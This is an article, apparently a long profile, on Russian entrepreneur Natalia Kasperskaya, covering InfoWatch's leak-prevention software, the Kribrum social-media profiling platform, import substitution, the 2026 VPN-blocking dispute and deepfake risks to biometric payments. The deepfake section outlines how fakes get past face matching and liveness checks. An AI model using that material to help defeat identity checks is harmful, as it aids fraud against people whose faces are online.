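# Natalia Kasperskaya on AI risks, regulation and Russian digital sovereignty

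## Who Natalia Kasperskaya is and what interests she represents

Natalia Kasperskaya (born 1966; English-language sources often write Natalya Kaspersky) is a Russian software entrepreneur. She co-founded the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab and is president of InfoWatch, a Moscow group that sells software to prevent data leaks. She also chairs Domestic Software (Otechestvenny Soft), an association of Russian software makers. She treats artificial intelligence mainly as a question of information security and of Russia's dependence on foreign technology.

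Two Russian policy terms recur in the debates Kasperskaya takes part in. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to run and control its own software, data and networks without depending on foreign suppliers. Import substitution is the Russian policy of replacing foreign products, here software, with domestic ones through purchasing rules, bans and tax relief. In Russia, discussion of digital sovereignty also extends to control over what people may read and use online. *The Great Russian Firewall*, a report from the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes a government increasingly determined to restrict the freedom of Runet, the part of the internet under Russian jurisdiction. Kasperskaya's 2026 dispute over VPNs (encrypted connections that also get round blocks) showed that a person can want Russian offices to use Russian software and still object to how the state blocks websites.

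### From antivirus software to InfoWatch

Kasperskaya studied applied mathematics in Moscow and entered the computer trade in January 1994 as a salesperson in a software and accessories shop. By September she was managing distribution of AntiViral Toolkit Pro, a program that her then husband, Eugene Kaspersky, and his team had been developing since 1991. Sales started at one or two hundred dollars a month. In 1997 they passed a million dollars, and the team formed its own company, Kaspersky Lab, on 26 June according to Kaspersky. She ran the company for ten years and built up its dealer network and its business abroad.

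Accounts of how that ended in 2007 differ. According to Kompania's magazine profile *С оптимизмом, за безопасность* (2012), Eugene Kaspersky pushed her out of the management. According to the business magazine Finans (2011), she decided that antivirus sales now needed professional managers. She stayed on as chair of the board and took over InfoWatch, until then a Kaspersky Lab side project whose product still had enormous problems after four years of work. She told Finans that InfoWatch would have been hard to sell at a high price and that there was no point in selling it cheaply. She agreed to take it on only if she got a controlling stake.

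She sold her Kaspersky Lab shares later. Wilson, in *Software pioneer InfoWatch outlines the country's high-tech future*, says she sold them all in 2007, which cannot be right because Kaspersky still called her "a significant minority shareholder" in January 2011, when the American investment firm General Atlantic bought into the company. VentureBeat's *Private equity firm General Atlantic takes $200M stake* names her as the seller of the whole 20 percent stake, but she told Finans that she had sold only a small portion of her shares, for several million dollars, and was still the third-largest holder. Eugene Kaspersky became chairman of the board that July, as Jacob (2011) reported in *Kaspersky Lab announces changes to its corporate governance*. The sale of her last shares is usually dated to 2011 as well, but a buyback that Kaspersky (2012) announced the following February included "some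 other individual shareholders", so the sale may not have finished until early 2012. She has had no part in the company since, so its statements are not evidence of her views.

InfoWatch was founded in 2003, although some biographies give December 2013. The company's own profile, *About Company*, and Finans, printed in early 2011, both date the business to 2003. The state registration number confirms this. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists and company records, gives it as 1037789034194, and the second and third digits of a Russian company's number show the year of registration. The 2013 date may be a one-digit error.

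### How a DLP system works

InfoWatch's main product is a data loss prevention (DLP) system, which inspects what employees send, copy or print in order to stop confidential data leaving an organisation. Antivirus software, by contrast, looks for hostile programs on a machine.

In a 2013 Gulf News interview, *Data loss prevention and protection technology is vital*, Kasperskaya described how InfoWatch's system works. InfoWatch puts a monitor on each channel through which information could leave the network, and a small program, called an agent, on each desktop computer to track what the user does there. Both send the data they collect to a central database, and software analyzes it. The customer also has to know which of its information is worth protecting. Kasperskaya said that more than 80 percent of companies do not know what information they have, so InfoWatch sorts it for them.

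Suppose a bank clerk attaches a spreadsheet of customers' names and passport numbers to an email and addresses it to a private mailbox. The clerk has renamed the file "holiday plans". That does not help, because the software opens the attachment and reads it. It finds several hundred names, each next to a number in the format of a Russian passport, and the bank has set a rule that such lists may not go to outside addresses. The system holds the message back, keeps a copy and sends a security officer the clerk's name, the machine and the time. (Had the clerk photographed the screen with a phone, the monitor on the mail channel would have had nothing to read.)

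InfoWatch learned how hard it is for software to read text when it entered the German market in 2008. Kasperskaya told Finans that German has verbs such as *ablegen*, whose prefix can separate and appear elsewhere in the sentence, and that Germans often join several words into one that no dictionary contains. The software could not handle either, and InfoWatch took a year to fix it.

In the Gulf News interview she called protection against leaks only a "side-effect" of DLP. She prized the system's ability to show an organisation which data left from which terminal, and so where its weak points are. Such software also closely monitors staff, and the current range extends that monitoring. The August 2026 version of a product called Prediction lets the customer adjust how it calculates risk and produces reports on individual employees, according to *InfoWatch Prediction лучше адаптируется под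 нужды компании* (2026) on the Russian technology news site CNews. CNews' *ГК InfoWatch расширила продуктовый портфель системой управления привилегированным доступом* (2026) reports that in September the group partnered with Web Control DC to offer control over privileged accounts, which give administrators access to almost everything.

### Who buys it

InfoWatch took years to break even. Kasperskaya first tried to sell through dealers, as Kaspersky Lab had done, but this didn't work because a DLP system is complicated and needs someone skilled to install it. InfoWatch also had to build a support service from scratch. By the estimates Finans quotes, revenue fell from $7.2 million in 2008 to $5 million in 2009, and the company first broke even, before interest, tax and depreciation, in 2010.

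InfoWatch is much larger now. IntelliNews' *Natalya Kasperskaya* (2026), a profile from May of that year, reports that the company has over 600 employees and over 3,000 customers, and that it dominates its segment in Russia. Its revenue in 2024 was 3.9 billion roubles (about $53 million), up by more than half on the year before, and its net profit doubled, according to the profile. The market-share percentages in circulation come mostly from Kasperskaya herself. She gave Finans an estimate of about half of the Russian market in 2010, and told Wilson 60 percent in the mid-2010s.

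The share of InfoWatch's revenue that comes from the state is not public. IntelliNews says that "many" of the company's customers are government agencies and public-sector companies, but neither IntelliNews nor InfoWatch's own profile gives a figure. Kasperskaya told Wilson that her clients have from 5,000 to 100,000 or more staff, and a good many Russian organisations of that size belong to the state, so the state's share is probably large.

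She has been open about what import substitution does for sales. With the policy under way, she told Wilson that "many leading Russian firms are switching to our software." Figures for the wider market give some support to this link. www1.ru's *Рынок информационной безопасности для госкомпаний вырос на 25% в 2024 году* (2025), citing data from the procurement analysts Tenderplan, reports that purchases of security software in 2024 grew by 24 percent at state-owned companies and 8.6 percent at state authorities. It credits import substitution, but names a higher average starting price per tender as the main cause. The largest rise went to VipNet, a line of network security products that InfoWatch does not make. Lawfare also notes that some of Russia's top cybersecurity firms made more money in 2024 than ever before, despite sanctions.

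### Kribrum and Nanosemantics

Kasperskaya told Finans in 2011 that she had put the proceeds of her share sale into three start-ups of her own, which she was developing with Igor Ashmanov, an IT entrepreneur and her second husband. A year later, in Kompania, she named two of her business projects as especially interesting. She described Kribrum as a system for monitoring the "information field" and managing reputations online. Nanosemantics developed artificial intelligence, in practice chatbots, that could, for example, help visitors find their way around a website or handle technical support.

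Kribrum came to sell much more than reputation management. Its *Информационная справка об АО «Крибрум»*, a company fact sheet marked confidential that the Russian investigative outlet iStories has put online, describes a platform that collects 140 million messages and 40 million images a day from 447 million social media accounts and more than 22,000 online media outlets. The platform deletes nothing and has kept full texts since 2014. The software draws up a "socio-psychological portrait" of every account from likes, reposts, friends and group memberships, maps the account's connections, and flags signs of risk such as extremist activity, mass unrest or the intention to break the law. The company cites long experience of working with state bodies and security agencies. As a sales document, the fact sheet is good evidence of what Kribrum offers and to whom, but it doesn't demonstrate that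 the portraits are accurate or that the warnings come true.

Whether Kasperskaya still has a stake in either firm is unclear. According to the fact sheet, she and Ashmanov founded Kribrum in 2010. In 2012 she counted both Kribrum and Nanosemantics among her own projects. Kribrum's company record at OpenSanctions names a director but no owners. OpenSanctions also lists Ashmanov as the company's president and shows Kribrum on the main United States sanctions list. The tapki.com business directory entry for Nanosemantics, *ООО "ЛАБОРАТОРИЯ НАНОСЕМАНТИКА"*, shows an active company with revenue of about 290 million roubles, but it names no owners either. Both firms have the same registered address as InfoWatch, a building on Vereiskaya Street in Moscow, which suggests the businesses are still close but does not prove shared ownership.

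### Her public posts

Kasperskaya co-founded the Domestic Software association, which has more than 300 member companies, and chairs its board. Members also elected her to lead its information security committee, which the association set up as part of the Digital Economy programme, the state's plan for digital development. InfoWatch's *Natalya Kaspersky Leads InfoSec Committee at 'Domestic Software'* lists the committee's first priorities, including unified standards for the Russian security industry and a model of the IT threats to the national economy. The committee held its first meeting at InfoWatch's office.

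According to the company's profile, she also heads the working group on information security within the Digital Economy programme and sits on the Expert Council on Russian Software at the Ministry of Digital Development. The profile is undated, but its staff figure of just over 400 is well below the present one, so one or both of these appointments may have lapsed. While she held them, she spoke for software makers, advised the state on policy for them, and sold to the state herself.

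Kasperskaya regularly attends Kremlin meetings open only to a select group of entrepreneurs, according to IntelliNews. Meduza's *Kaspersky Lab co-founder says FSB unit overseeing internet blocking has 'no idea'* (2026), drawing on the independent business outlet The Bell, reports that President Vladimir Putin has "repeatedly listened" to her requests. Her lobbying has won tax concessions for software companies, but people in the industry gave her little chance against the security services. When Telegram channels were casting her as the leader of a "digital resistance" in May 2026, she found it amusing because she had "always sincerely considered [herself] a statist and a patriot".

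### Which of her positions would help her businesses

Import substitution is the clearest case of a policy that helps her business, and she has made the connection herself. Rules that steer ministries and state banks away from foreign security software leave InfoWatch with fewer competitors for their contracts. InfoWatch also receives tax relief for software companies, as do the other members of her association.

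According to Kompania, when Dmitry Medvedev was president, Kasperskaya proposed to him a commission that would sort internet content into categories to protect children from violence, pornography and extremism. Medvedev asked her to develop the idea, and one of her companies was going to carry out the project she had suggested. She told the magazine that this was an instruction from the president and that carrying it out was a matter of prestige for the company.

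IntelliNews reports that Kasperskaya and Ashmanov have both supported a "sovereign internet", a Russian network cut off from the global one and giving access only to selected sites, though it doesn't quote her or give a date. Such a network would keep out foreign suppliers, and a state that wanted to police it would have more use for the kind of monitoring Kribrum sells.

The Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, has her on its list of "war enablers". In its entry on her, reproduced in OpenSanctions' *Natalya Kaspersky*, the foundation accuses her of promoting infrastructure for state surveillance and censorship and of benefiting significantly from contracts with the state and state-controlled companies. Kribrum's fact sheet offers some support for the surveillance charge. The entry gives no amounts for the contracts. Benefiting from them would not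 establish her motive, because someone who believed from the start that Russia should make its own security software might well have gone into that business.

Some of her positions fit her interests less neatly. Her complaints about VPN blocking match the needs of InfoWatch's developers, but they set her against the agencies whose goodwill a supplier to the state would want to keep. Her criticism of large language models, the text-producing neural networks behind ChatGPT, also seems unlikely to help anyone sell chatbots. In August 2025 she told an audience at Novosibirsk State University that the models were greatly overrated and would soon go into decline, according to the university's *Meeting with the president of the group of companies InfoWatch* (2025).

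## Domestic software and the 2026 dispute over VPN blocking

The argument for import substitution is that foreign suppliers can cut off Russian customers, may collect data about them, and dominate the market, which keeps Russian firms too small to compete. Kasperskaya's statements with known dates mostly concern the risk of being cut off, which has happened to her own company.

### The case for domestic software

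After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many foreign code repositories (sites from which programmers download ready-made parts of programs) stopped accepting connections from Russian addresses, according to IntelliNews' *Russia plans a state-run VPN* (2026). In spring 2026 Kasperskaya told members of Domestic Software that almost all her developers had to work through a VPN for this reason, and that InfoWatch was close to coming under sanctions. Her remarks are reported second-hand, by sources of The Bell quoted in Meduza.

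Suppliers can cut Russia off, and switching to Russian software doesn't necessarily solve that problem. The business daily Kommersant, cited by IntelliNews, estimates that open-source software makes up 50 to 90 percent of development projects in the country, and Russian firms download much of it from foreign sites such as GitHub and PyPI. A ministry that replaces an American program with a Russian one no longer has to fear that the American vendor will cancel its licence, but the Russian vendor may still need an American website to fix the product.

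No dated statement by Kasperskaya on data collection by foreign office software is available, but the Russian state has pressed the issue hard. On 2 June 2026 the FSB, the Federal Security Service, said that foreign intelligence services had planted eavesdropping tools on the phones of senior officials, and alleged that the American company Cloudflare was involved. The FSB is hardly a neutral source, since Russia had been blocking Cloudflare since March 2025. Switching to Russian software changes who can collect the data but doesn't stop the collection, and InfoWatch's own products, for example, record what employees do.

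The third premise is the old argument for protecting young industries. A foreign vendor spreads its development costs over customers worldwide, while a Russian newcomer has to recover them at home, so it needs guaranteed orders until it can catch up. The policy brought InfoWatch customers, as she told Wilson, but that doesn't show that foreign vendors had been holding the company back. By her own estimate, it already had about half of its market in 2010, years before the main purchasing rules.

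### What she asked for and what she got

Those rules date from June 2015, when Federal Law No. 188-FZ set up a state register of Russian software. From January 2016, a government body that wanted a foreign program had to explain why no program on the register would do. A presidential decree of March 2022 barred state bodies from using foreign software in their most important infrastructure from 2025. Kasperskaya's part in drafting these measures is unclear, but she has had a part in applying them. She has sat on the ministry's expert council, which considers applications to the register, and her association represents companies that apply.

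Her best-documented success concerns tax. At a meeting of entrepreneurs with Putin in the mid-2010s, she pointed out that the government was due to withdraw some of the IT sector's privileges the following year. A few days later the government dropped the plan, although the finance ministry and other agencies vehemently opposed keeping the privileges. IntelliNews attributes this story to Maria Kolomychenko, a correspondent for The Bell, who told it on a podcast about a decade later. The timing suggests that Kasperskaya's plea mattered, though others may have been lobbying too. IntelliNews also credits Kasperskaya with persuading the government "more recently" not to raise value added tax (VAT) for Russian IT firms, but doesn't give a date or explain how she did it.

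According to *Russian FSB Cracks Down on VPNs*, from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, an IT company that lost its state accreditation would lose its VAT exemption and pay income tax at 25 percent instead of 5. Its staff would lose their deferments from military service and their access to special mortgages. *Ministry of Digital Development Asked Major Runet Platforms to Help Block VPNs* (2026), from www1.ru, reports that at a meeting on 30 March the ministry told Sber, Yandex, VK and other large platforms to block visitors who had a VPN switched on. The platforms had until 15 April, and those that refused risked their accreditation. The state was now using tax relief that Kasperskaya had helped to defend to enlist software companies in a campaign she would soon criticise.

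She took up tax again in October 2026, this time for businesses well outside her own trade. Delovaya Rossiya, a business lobby group, had proposed lowering the revenue limit for the simplified tax system from 60 million roubles a year to 20 million. In a Telegram post quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Rosyjska milionerka uderza w Kreml* (2026), Kasperskaya answered that a firm of that size has at most five employees and can't afford an accountant. She estimated that the change would bring the budget 150 to 200 billion roubles, and calculated that a 10 percent levy on the 2025 profits of the four largest state banks would bring in 230 billion. Her proposal might benefit small software firms, but it would also benefit bakeries and hairdressers, which is some evidence that she doesn't lobby only for her members.

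### The charge of protectionism

The objection to import substitution is that customers pay more for weaker products while the protected firms keep the extra money. Kasperskaya's remarks to her members imply a reply, though she did not frame it as one, that customers who depend on a foreign supplier also lose out when it leaves.

Russian security software has largely replaced foreign products. The foreign share of the Russian market for endpoint security (protection for computers, phones and servers) fell from 26 percent in 2021 to 4.6 percent in 2025, according to the news agency APN's summary of a report by the Centre for Strategic Research. The market grew by 15 percent in 2025 to 40 billion roubles, and the five largest suppliers are now all Russian. But this was the easiest field in which to replace foreign products, because Kaspersky Lab and Dr.Web had been strong in it for decades.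 Western suppliers also left Russia during those four years, so the figures can't separate the effect of purchasing rules from the effect of the war. Nor do they cover engineering design software or databases, where Russian firms had less to start from.

There is less evidence on price and quality. The higher starting prices in Tenderplan's 2024 data fit the charge, but could also reflect inflation or larger orders. CNews' *Удар по своим. Блокировки VPN уничтожают российскую ИТ-отрасль* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the quality of Russian mobile software, with tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. That is a bad sign for a policy promoted mainly on security grounds, but attributing the fall to protection would require comparing these apps with foreign ones or with Russian apps from before the policy.

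The members of Kasperskaya's software association clearly benefit. Their customers will benefit too, but largely only if Russian vendors can keep their products up to date, which the Russian state itself began to make harder in 2026.

### Why VPN blocking hits software firms

A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a server, which decrypts it and passes it on. Filtering equipment on a Russian operator's network can't read the contents, but it can see the server's address, the volume and timing of the data, and the opening exchange in which the two ends agree on encryption keys. An accountant connecting to the office from home and a teenager connecting to Instagram may well use the same protocol (the set of rules for this exchange), in which case their connections look alike. www1.ru states that no technical method reliably distinguishes a corporate VPN from a prohibited one.

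Roskomnadzor, the state agency that supervises communications and blocks websites, therefore keeps a list of addresses exempt from blocking. On 22 April 2026 it announced that it had given more than 57,000 addresses and subnets, belonging to 1,730 companies, access to foreign resources. Its promise not to restrict corporate VPNs covered only traffic "within domestic communication networks", and a company that needed foreign sites had to apply. *Roskomnadzor confirms* (2026), a legal notice about the announcement, overstates this promise in its headline, which says that corporate VPNs "remain unrestricted".

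Services for bypassing blocks got onto the list by disguising themselves as corporate VPNs, according to an undated report by the radio station Говорит Москва, *В России произошла одна из крупнейших за долгое время волн блокировок VPN*. The ministry responded by proposing stricter checks. According to Meduza, Kasperskaya refused Roskomnadzor's offer to add InfoWatch's addresses because anyone who saw the list could identify the company's VPN and, from abroad, cut off its access to repositories.

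Suppose a programmer in Moscow has to fix a security flaw in a program that reads email attachments. The flaw is in a third-party component, and the repaired version is on a foreign repository. The repository may block a direct connection from a Russian address, and the Russian filter may drop a connection made through a VPN. If the download fails, the customer's copy stays vulnerable. If the component needs three others to run, all four downloads have to succeed.

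Russian developers repeatedly lost access to programming resources in 2026. IntelliNews lists the loss of the repository for the programming language Rust, an outage of several hours at the Linux repository Debian in April, and GitHub's unavailability through VPNs from May. In early June users could not reach PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, because connections broke off while user and server were setting up encryption. CNews, citing Kommersant, reports that the IT group Softline said developers who use open-source tools were hit hardest and were also losing cloud development environments. ComNews' *Регуляторные риски геймдева* (2026) says game studios had the same trouble from both sides, because Western companies restrict Russian developers' access to tools and the Russian authorities fight the VPNs that the studios use to hide their location.

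### From the bank outage to "digital resistance"

Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) found that by mid-2025 Russians could hardly open Instagram, Facebook or YouTube without a VPN. Control of the blocking then moved to the FSB's Second Service, which specialises in political cases. Its head, Alexei Sedov, promised Putin he would "restore order on the internet" and received a free hand, according to sources in The Bell's *Runet gets a new boss*. In the first half of April 2026, the government blocked Telegram almost completely and stepped up its action against VPNs, according to OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026).

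On the morning of 3 April, customers of Sberbank, VTB, Alfa-Bank and other large banks could not open their apps, transfer money or withdraw cash. Many businesses accepted only cash for hours. Kasperskaya wrote on Telegram that the cause was not an enemy attack but "our very own Roskomnadzor", which she said had knocked out half the services on the Russian internet in its fight against VPNs. She apologised soon afterwards for her "hasty conclusions", after the agency's head, Andrei Lipov, told her that the fault lay in Sberbank's own services.

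Kasperskaya's apology doesn't settle whether her original accusation was right, because she relied on the word of the man whose agency she had accused. The National Payment Card System also blamed a technical fault at one bank, according to ThaiCERT's *Major System Outage Disrupts Banking and Payment Services Across Russia for Hours*. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, blamed the VPN crackdown, and Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN Crackdown Caused Bank Outage, Telegram Founder Says* (2026) mentions reports that the filtering systems were overloaded. Both explanations can be true, because an overloaded filter could disrupt a bank's services in a way that looks like a fault at the bank.

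In early May, The Bell reported that Kasperskaya had met officers of the Second Service in late April to discuss VPNs. One industry source said she told colleagues that the officers had "absolutely no idea" how networks work. Others said she complained that InfoWatch's own systems kept breaking because the blocks were "completely random", and that staff were worn out by having to find out each day what had stopped working.

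Kasperskaya denied the meeting on Telegram on 10 May, writing "I did not meet with the FSB", as IntelliNews quotes her. Accounts differ on whether she said she had asked for one. IntelliNews quotes her as saying she had only discussed the possibility with a few colleagues, "in a hypothetical context", while Meduza reports her saying that she had requested a meeting with the Second Service and nobody had got back to her. The IntelliNews version is a little more likely to be what she wrote, because it is a quotation and Meduza's is a paraphrase. Both outlets report her main claim, that the FSB never contacted her. The Bell's sources are anonymous, and Kasperskaya had good reason to deny an embarrassing leak, so it remains unproven whether the meeting took place.

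In another passage that IntelliNews quotes, she wrote that "digital resistance" came from people losing mobile services they were used to, and was not a political movement. Someone had decided to take these services away "without any grounds or explanation". She compared the reaction to a law of physics, in which pressure produces resistance. The resistance had no leaders yet, she wrote, and she was certainly not one, "but God forbid they should appear". A loyalist could read this as friendly advice to the Kremlin, but it is also a warning.

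### The June meeting and what followed

On 8 June Roskomnadzor met behind closed doors with large IT companies, including Yandex, VK, 1C and InfoWatch. Its officials would not discuss the reasons for the blocks, saying that they were carrying out orders and that the decisions were confidential.

Ashmanov published an unofficial transcript the next day and later deleted it. In the part that Meduza's *Russian media censor calls Telegram block 'not so bad after all'* (2026) reproduces, Kasperskaya asks Oleg Terlyakov, Roskomnadzor's deputy head, whether the agency has managed to block Telegram, and he says yes. She asks who in the room still uses it, and everyone raises a hand. Terlyakov replies that in that case they have nothing to worry about. The transcript is weak evidence for exact words, since Ashmanov is Kasperskaya's husband and deleted it, but her own account in Эксперт's *Наталья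 Касперская рассказала об обсуждении блокировки Telegram с РКН* agrees on the substance. In it, she says that the agency considers the blocks a success but that they produce no result. On 11 June the news site Nakanune.RU reported her call for Roskomnadzor to assess how well the blocks work and whether they justify the time and public money.

A room of IT executives is a poor sample because they know better than most people how to bypass a filter. OSW provides broader evidence from the first quarter of 2026, when Telegram lost few users despite months of restrictions, but that was before the near-total block in April.

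Roskomnadzor responded to the developers by proposing a "state VPN" through which approved companies could reach foreign sites. An industry source told The Bell that if all Russian software firms connected through one VPN, a foreign repository could block them all at once. Kasperskaya had refused the list of exempt addresses because of the same weakness. Another source asked who would decide which companies deserved access.

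The blocking continued, and Kolomychenko (2026) expected a war of attrition in which Roskomnadzor improves its tools and VPN developers adapt, with no clear winner. In October the ministry revived the idea of charging users for international traffic above 50 gigabytes, according to CNews' *Удар по VPN* (2026). Antipov (2026) analysed 1.3 million messages and reported in *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов* that the filters were working faster by December. Fraudsters had meanwhile begun to spread malicious software through sites offering a non-existent "state VPN", and CNews' *Злоумышленники начали предлагать вредоносное ПО под видом «государственного» VPN* (2026) describes a growing number of these sites.

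Kasperskaya had failed to change the Kremlin's mind, as people in the industry had predicted. The FSB apparently presents the internet to Putin as a matter of security, the founder of one IT company told The Bell, and she can't compete on security. Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* treats the fight with Telegram and VPNs as a critical test of how far the regime's power reaches. If the Kremlin sees it that way too, broken software builds were never likely to sway it.

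### The sovereign internet

The Anti-Corruption Foundation has accused Kasperskaya of promoting censorship. Russia's 2019 sovereign internet law obliged operators to install the state-controlled equipment that now filters VPNs, so critics could argue that she helped bring about the blocking she complains of by supporting a "sovereign internet". They could also say that she favoured control of the network until it affected her own developers.

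The other reading is that her view has not changed, and that she still wants the state to control the Russian internet but expects it to do so competently. Most of what she said in 2026 fits this. She complained that the blocks were random, broke the wrong things, and cost money without working. She did not argue that Russians have a right to read what they like, and years earlier she had proposed a commission to sort internet content into categories. The main exception is her remark about taking services away without explanation, though even there she was asking the state to give reasons more than to allow freedom.

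The second reading fits her statements better, but it doesn't remove the contradiction. Even if brilliant engineers ran it, a network limited to selected sites would cut her developers off from any foreign repositories not on the list, and many foreign repositories refuse Russian addresses anyway. At the June meeting, Roskomnadzor proposed a Russian repository of free software as a solution. It would soon go out of date unless someone kept copying new versions from abroad, which would probably require a VPN.

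## Deepfakes, biometric identification and personal data

Biometric identification means recognising a person by face, voice or another bodily feature. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that a neural network makes to imitate a real person. In Sochi on 17 September 2021, Kasperskaya said no defence against deepfakes existed and using biometric data was therefore dangerous, according to TASS's *IT guru warns that biometric data faces unstoppable dangers from deepfakes*. She cited "hacking experiments" in which Amazon had missed 75 percent of cases and Microsoft 66 percent. She said that, in theory, it isn't difficult to find a face on the internet and pay with it online, and the face's owner would struggle to prove they had nothing to do with it. She advised people not to submit biometric data until a reliable defence existed.

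### The study behind the figures

TASS does not name a study. The closest match is *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2021) by Tariq, Jeon and Woo of Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. They tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Korean company Naver that identify celebrities in photographs. The researchers gathered about 16,200 fake faces from five collections, cropped each picture to the face and uploaded it to the services. They counted an attack as successful if the service named the celebrity whom the fake imitated.

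The results depended heavily on how the fake was made. "Talking head" fakes, in which software animates a real picture of the victim with someone else's movements and expressions, fooled Microsoft 78.0 percent of the time and Amazon 68.7 percent. Face swaps, which paste the victim's face onto another person in a video, fooled Microsoft at most 21.3 percent of the time and Amazon at most 11.3 percent. Across all five collections, the fakes fooled Microsoft 33.1 percent of the time and Amazon 28.0 percent.

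Kasperskaya may have had another test in mind, but if this was her source, she reported it badly. She swapped the companies' figures, each of which is about three percentage points off the worst-case result, and presented the worst case as the general one. The press also focused on the worst case. VentureBeat's *Study warns deepfakes can fool facial recognition*, for example, gave Microsoft's rate as "up to 78%". The researchers used commercial services that cost about a dollar per thousand requests, and did not hack anything. "Missed" is also misleading, because the services were used to identify the person in the picture, not to detect fakes, and "Emma Watson" is in a sense the correct answer for a good fake of Emma Watson.

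Her claim that there was no defence was also too strong, though she could fairly have said that there was no defence a bank should rely on. Tariq and colleagues tried putting a deepfake detector in front of each service, and report that the best version cut the deepfakes' success rate to 0.5 percent for Amazon and 0.6 percent for Microsoft. Those figures are probably too low. They equal the original success rates multiplied by the detector's 1.8 percent error rate, which suggests that the researchers calculated them by assuming that fakes that get past the detector are no more likely than others to get past the recogniser. The researchers also trained the detector on the same kinds of fakes that they tested it on, and they warned that existing detectors might fail against new kinds.

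### How a fake face passes the check

When a customer enrols, a neural network turns a photograph of their face into a list of numbers, called a template, which the system stores. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. At the next payment, the network turns a new image into a second list, and the system measures how similar the two are. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the payment goes through. A higher threshold blocks more impostors but also rejects more real customers, for instance those standing in bad light.

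For this task, the system only has to decide whether two pictures show the same person, not name a celebrity. The Korean researchers tested this too, comparing the fakes that Amazon's service had not recognised as anyone famous with real photographs of the victims. Between 30 and 94 percent of these fakes, depending on the collection, still scored above the service's default similarity threshold. A bank could set a stricter threshold, but this result supports Kasperskaya's warning about payments better than the figures she quoted.

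A deepfake works because it reproduces the features the network uses to calculate the template. The attacker can play it on a screen held up to the camera, or use software that feeds the video into the app in place of the camera's picture.

A liveness check tries to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. The software looks for depth, reflections or the edge of a screen, or tells the user to turn their head. These checks easily catch a printed photograph. A real-time deepfake can turn its head when told to, so the app also needs to verify that the video comes from the phone's own camera. GlobalSpec's *Study: Deepfakes can trick some facial recognition systems* describes how researchers used a testing tool called LiveBugger to get deepfakes past the liveness checks of various apps.

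People can replace a leaked password, but someone whose face leaks will enrol again with the same face, and the thief's fake will match the new template too. Changing the way the system calculates templates helps if the thief stole only the old templates, but not if the thief has a photograph. Vesti.ru's *Лантратова предупредила о последствиях утечек персональных данных* (2026) reports that Russia's human rights ombudsman, Yana Lantratova, made the same comparison with passwords in September 2026. Most people's faces are already online, so the system's security depends on the liveness check.

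### One hundred attempts

If a fraudster tried to make 100 payments with fake faces, each imitating a different victim, Amazon's service would let 75 through and Microsoft's 66 at the miss rates Kasperskaya gave. At the study's overall rates, Amazon's would let 28 through and Microsoft's 33. If the best detector screened the faces first, on average fewer than one would get past either service.

A fraudster can also try the same victim repeatedly. At a miss rate of 75 percent, two independent attempts give a 94 percent chance of getting in at least once. Even at 0.5 percent, 100 attempts give about a 39 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a poor fake will probably fail again for the same reason, and a bank can lock the account after a few failures. Repeated attempts still help, though. In one collection of face swaps, with about 97 fakes per celebrity, only 21.3 percent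 of the fakes fooled Microsoft's system, but at least one fake of each of the 58 celebrities did.

Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and Sungkyunkwan University, where the 2021 study came from, tested 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes (*Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*, 2025). The 2021 detector had been 98 percent accurate on fakes like those it was trained on, but fraudsters can use other kinds.

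Deepfakes have become cheaper. Kaspersky (2025), her former company, found darknet advertisements for real-time fake video from $50 and fake voice from $30, where earlier offers had cost between $300 and $20,000 a minute. Its headline claim that prices have fallen 400-fold compares the most expensive old offer with the cheapest new one. Comparing the cheapest offers from each period gives a sixfold drop. The advertisements don't prove that the products can fool a bank, but identity checks are now a recognised target, and the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) is devoted to deepfake attacks on them. Romero-Moreno argues in *The enforced technical mandate* that financial fraud with deepfakes has outpaced the law.

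Five years later, Kasperskaya's warning has held up better than the evidence she gave for it, and Russian banks are still working on the problem. In November 2026, CNews reported that T-Bank was looking for data to train and test a liveness model, in formats that follow Levels 1 and 2 of the American testing laboratory iBeta. Those levels cover objects shown to a camera, such as photographs, screens and masks, but not video fed directly into the app, so T-Bank will need other tests for that.

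### The state biometric system and the single centre

A December 2022 law took Russia further in the direction she had warned against by making the state's Unified Biometric System the central store for the face and voice data that banks and other organisations collect. No dated comment by Kasperskaya on this system is available, though her advice in Sochi would apply to it.

The operator, the Centre for Biometric Technologies, denies that a copied face gives access to the system. It told the Moscow city news agency Moskva that a malicious app with access to a phone's camera does not gain access to the stored data, that the system checks for a live person, and that sensitive operations require further confirmation. It conceded that criminals can use photographs and voice samples to make deepfakes and deceive people. Requiring a second form of confirmation is a good answer to the example of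 the 100 attempts, because the fraudster would need more than a face. The claim about the liveness check comes from the operator itself, so an outside test would be better evidence.

A general principle of Kasperskaya's counts against such a store. "A single centre is a single point of attack," she said in South Ural State University's *Information Security Issues Cannot Be Postponed until Later!* (2023), an interview after a conference in Chelyabinsk. She said a distributed system is harder to manage but also harder to disable. She was talking about industrial equipment, though, and the principle applies less well to biometrics. A factory with ten control centres can lose one and keep working, but if ten banks each hold the same customer's facial data, a thief has ten chances to steal it, and some of the banks will have poor security. Roskomnadzor recorded 135 database leaks in 2024. Splitting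 up the data makes a theft less damaging only if each store holds data on different people.

In the same interview she recalled Mirai, a virus that attacked internet-connected cameras whose traffic was not encrypted. She said the only solution was to throw the cameras away and buy better ones. People can't replace their faces, which is a good argument for considering security before collecting facial data.

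In 2021, Kasperskaya proposed criminal punishment for data leaks. Russia partly adopted this approach in late 2024, when it made trading in illegally obtained personal data a crime, with heavier penalties for biometric data. It also sharply raised the fines for companies that leak data.

### Phones and televisions that listen

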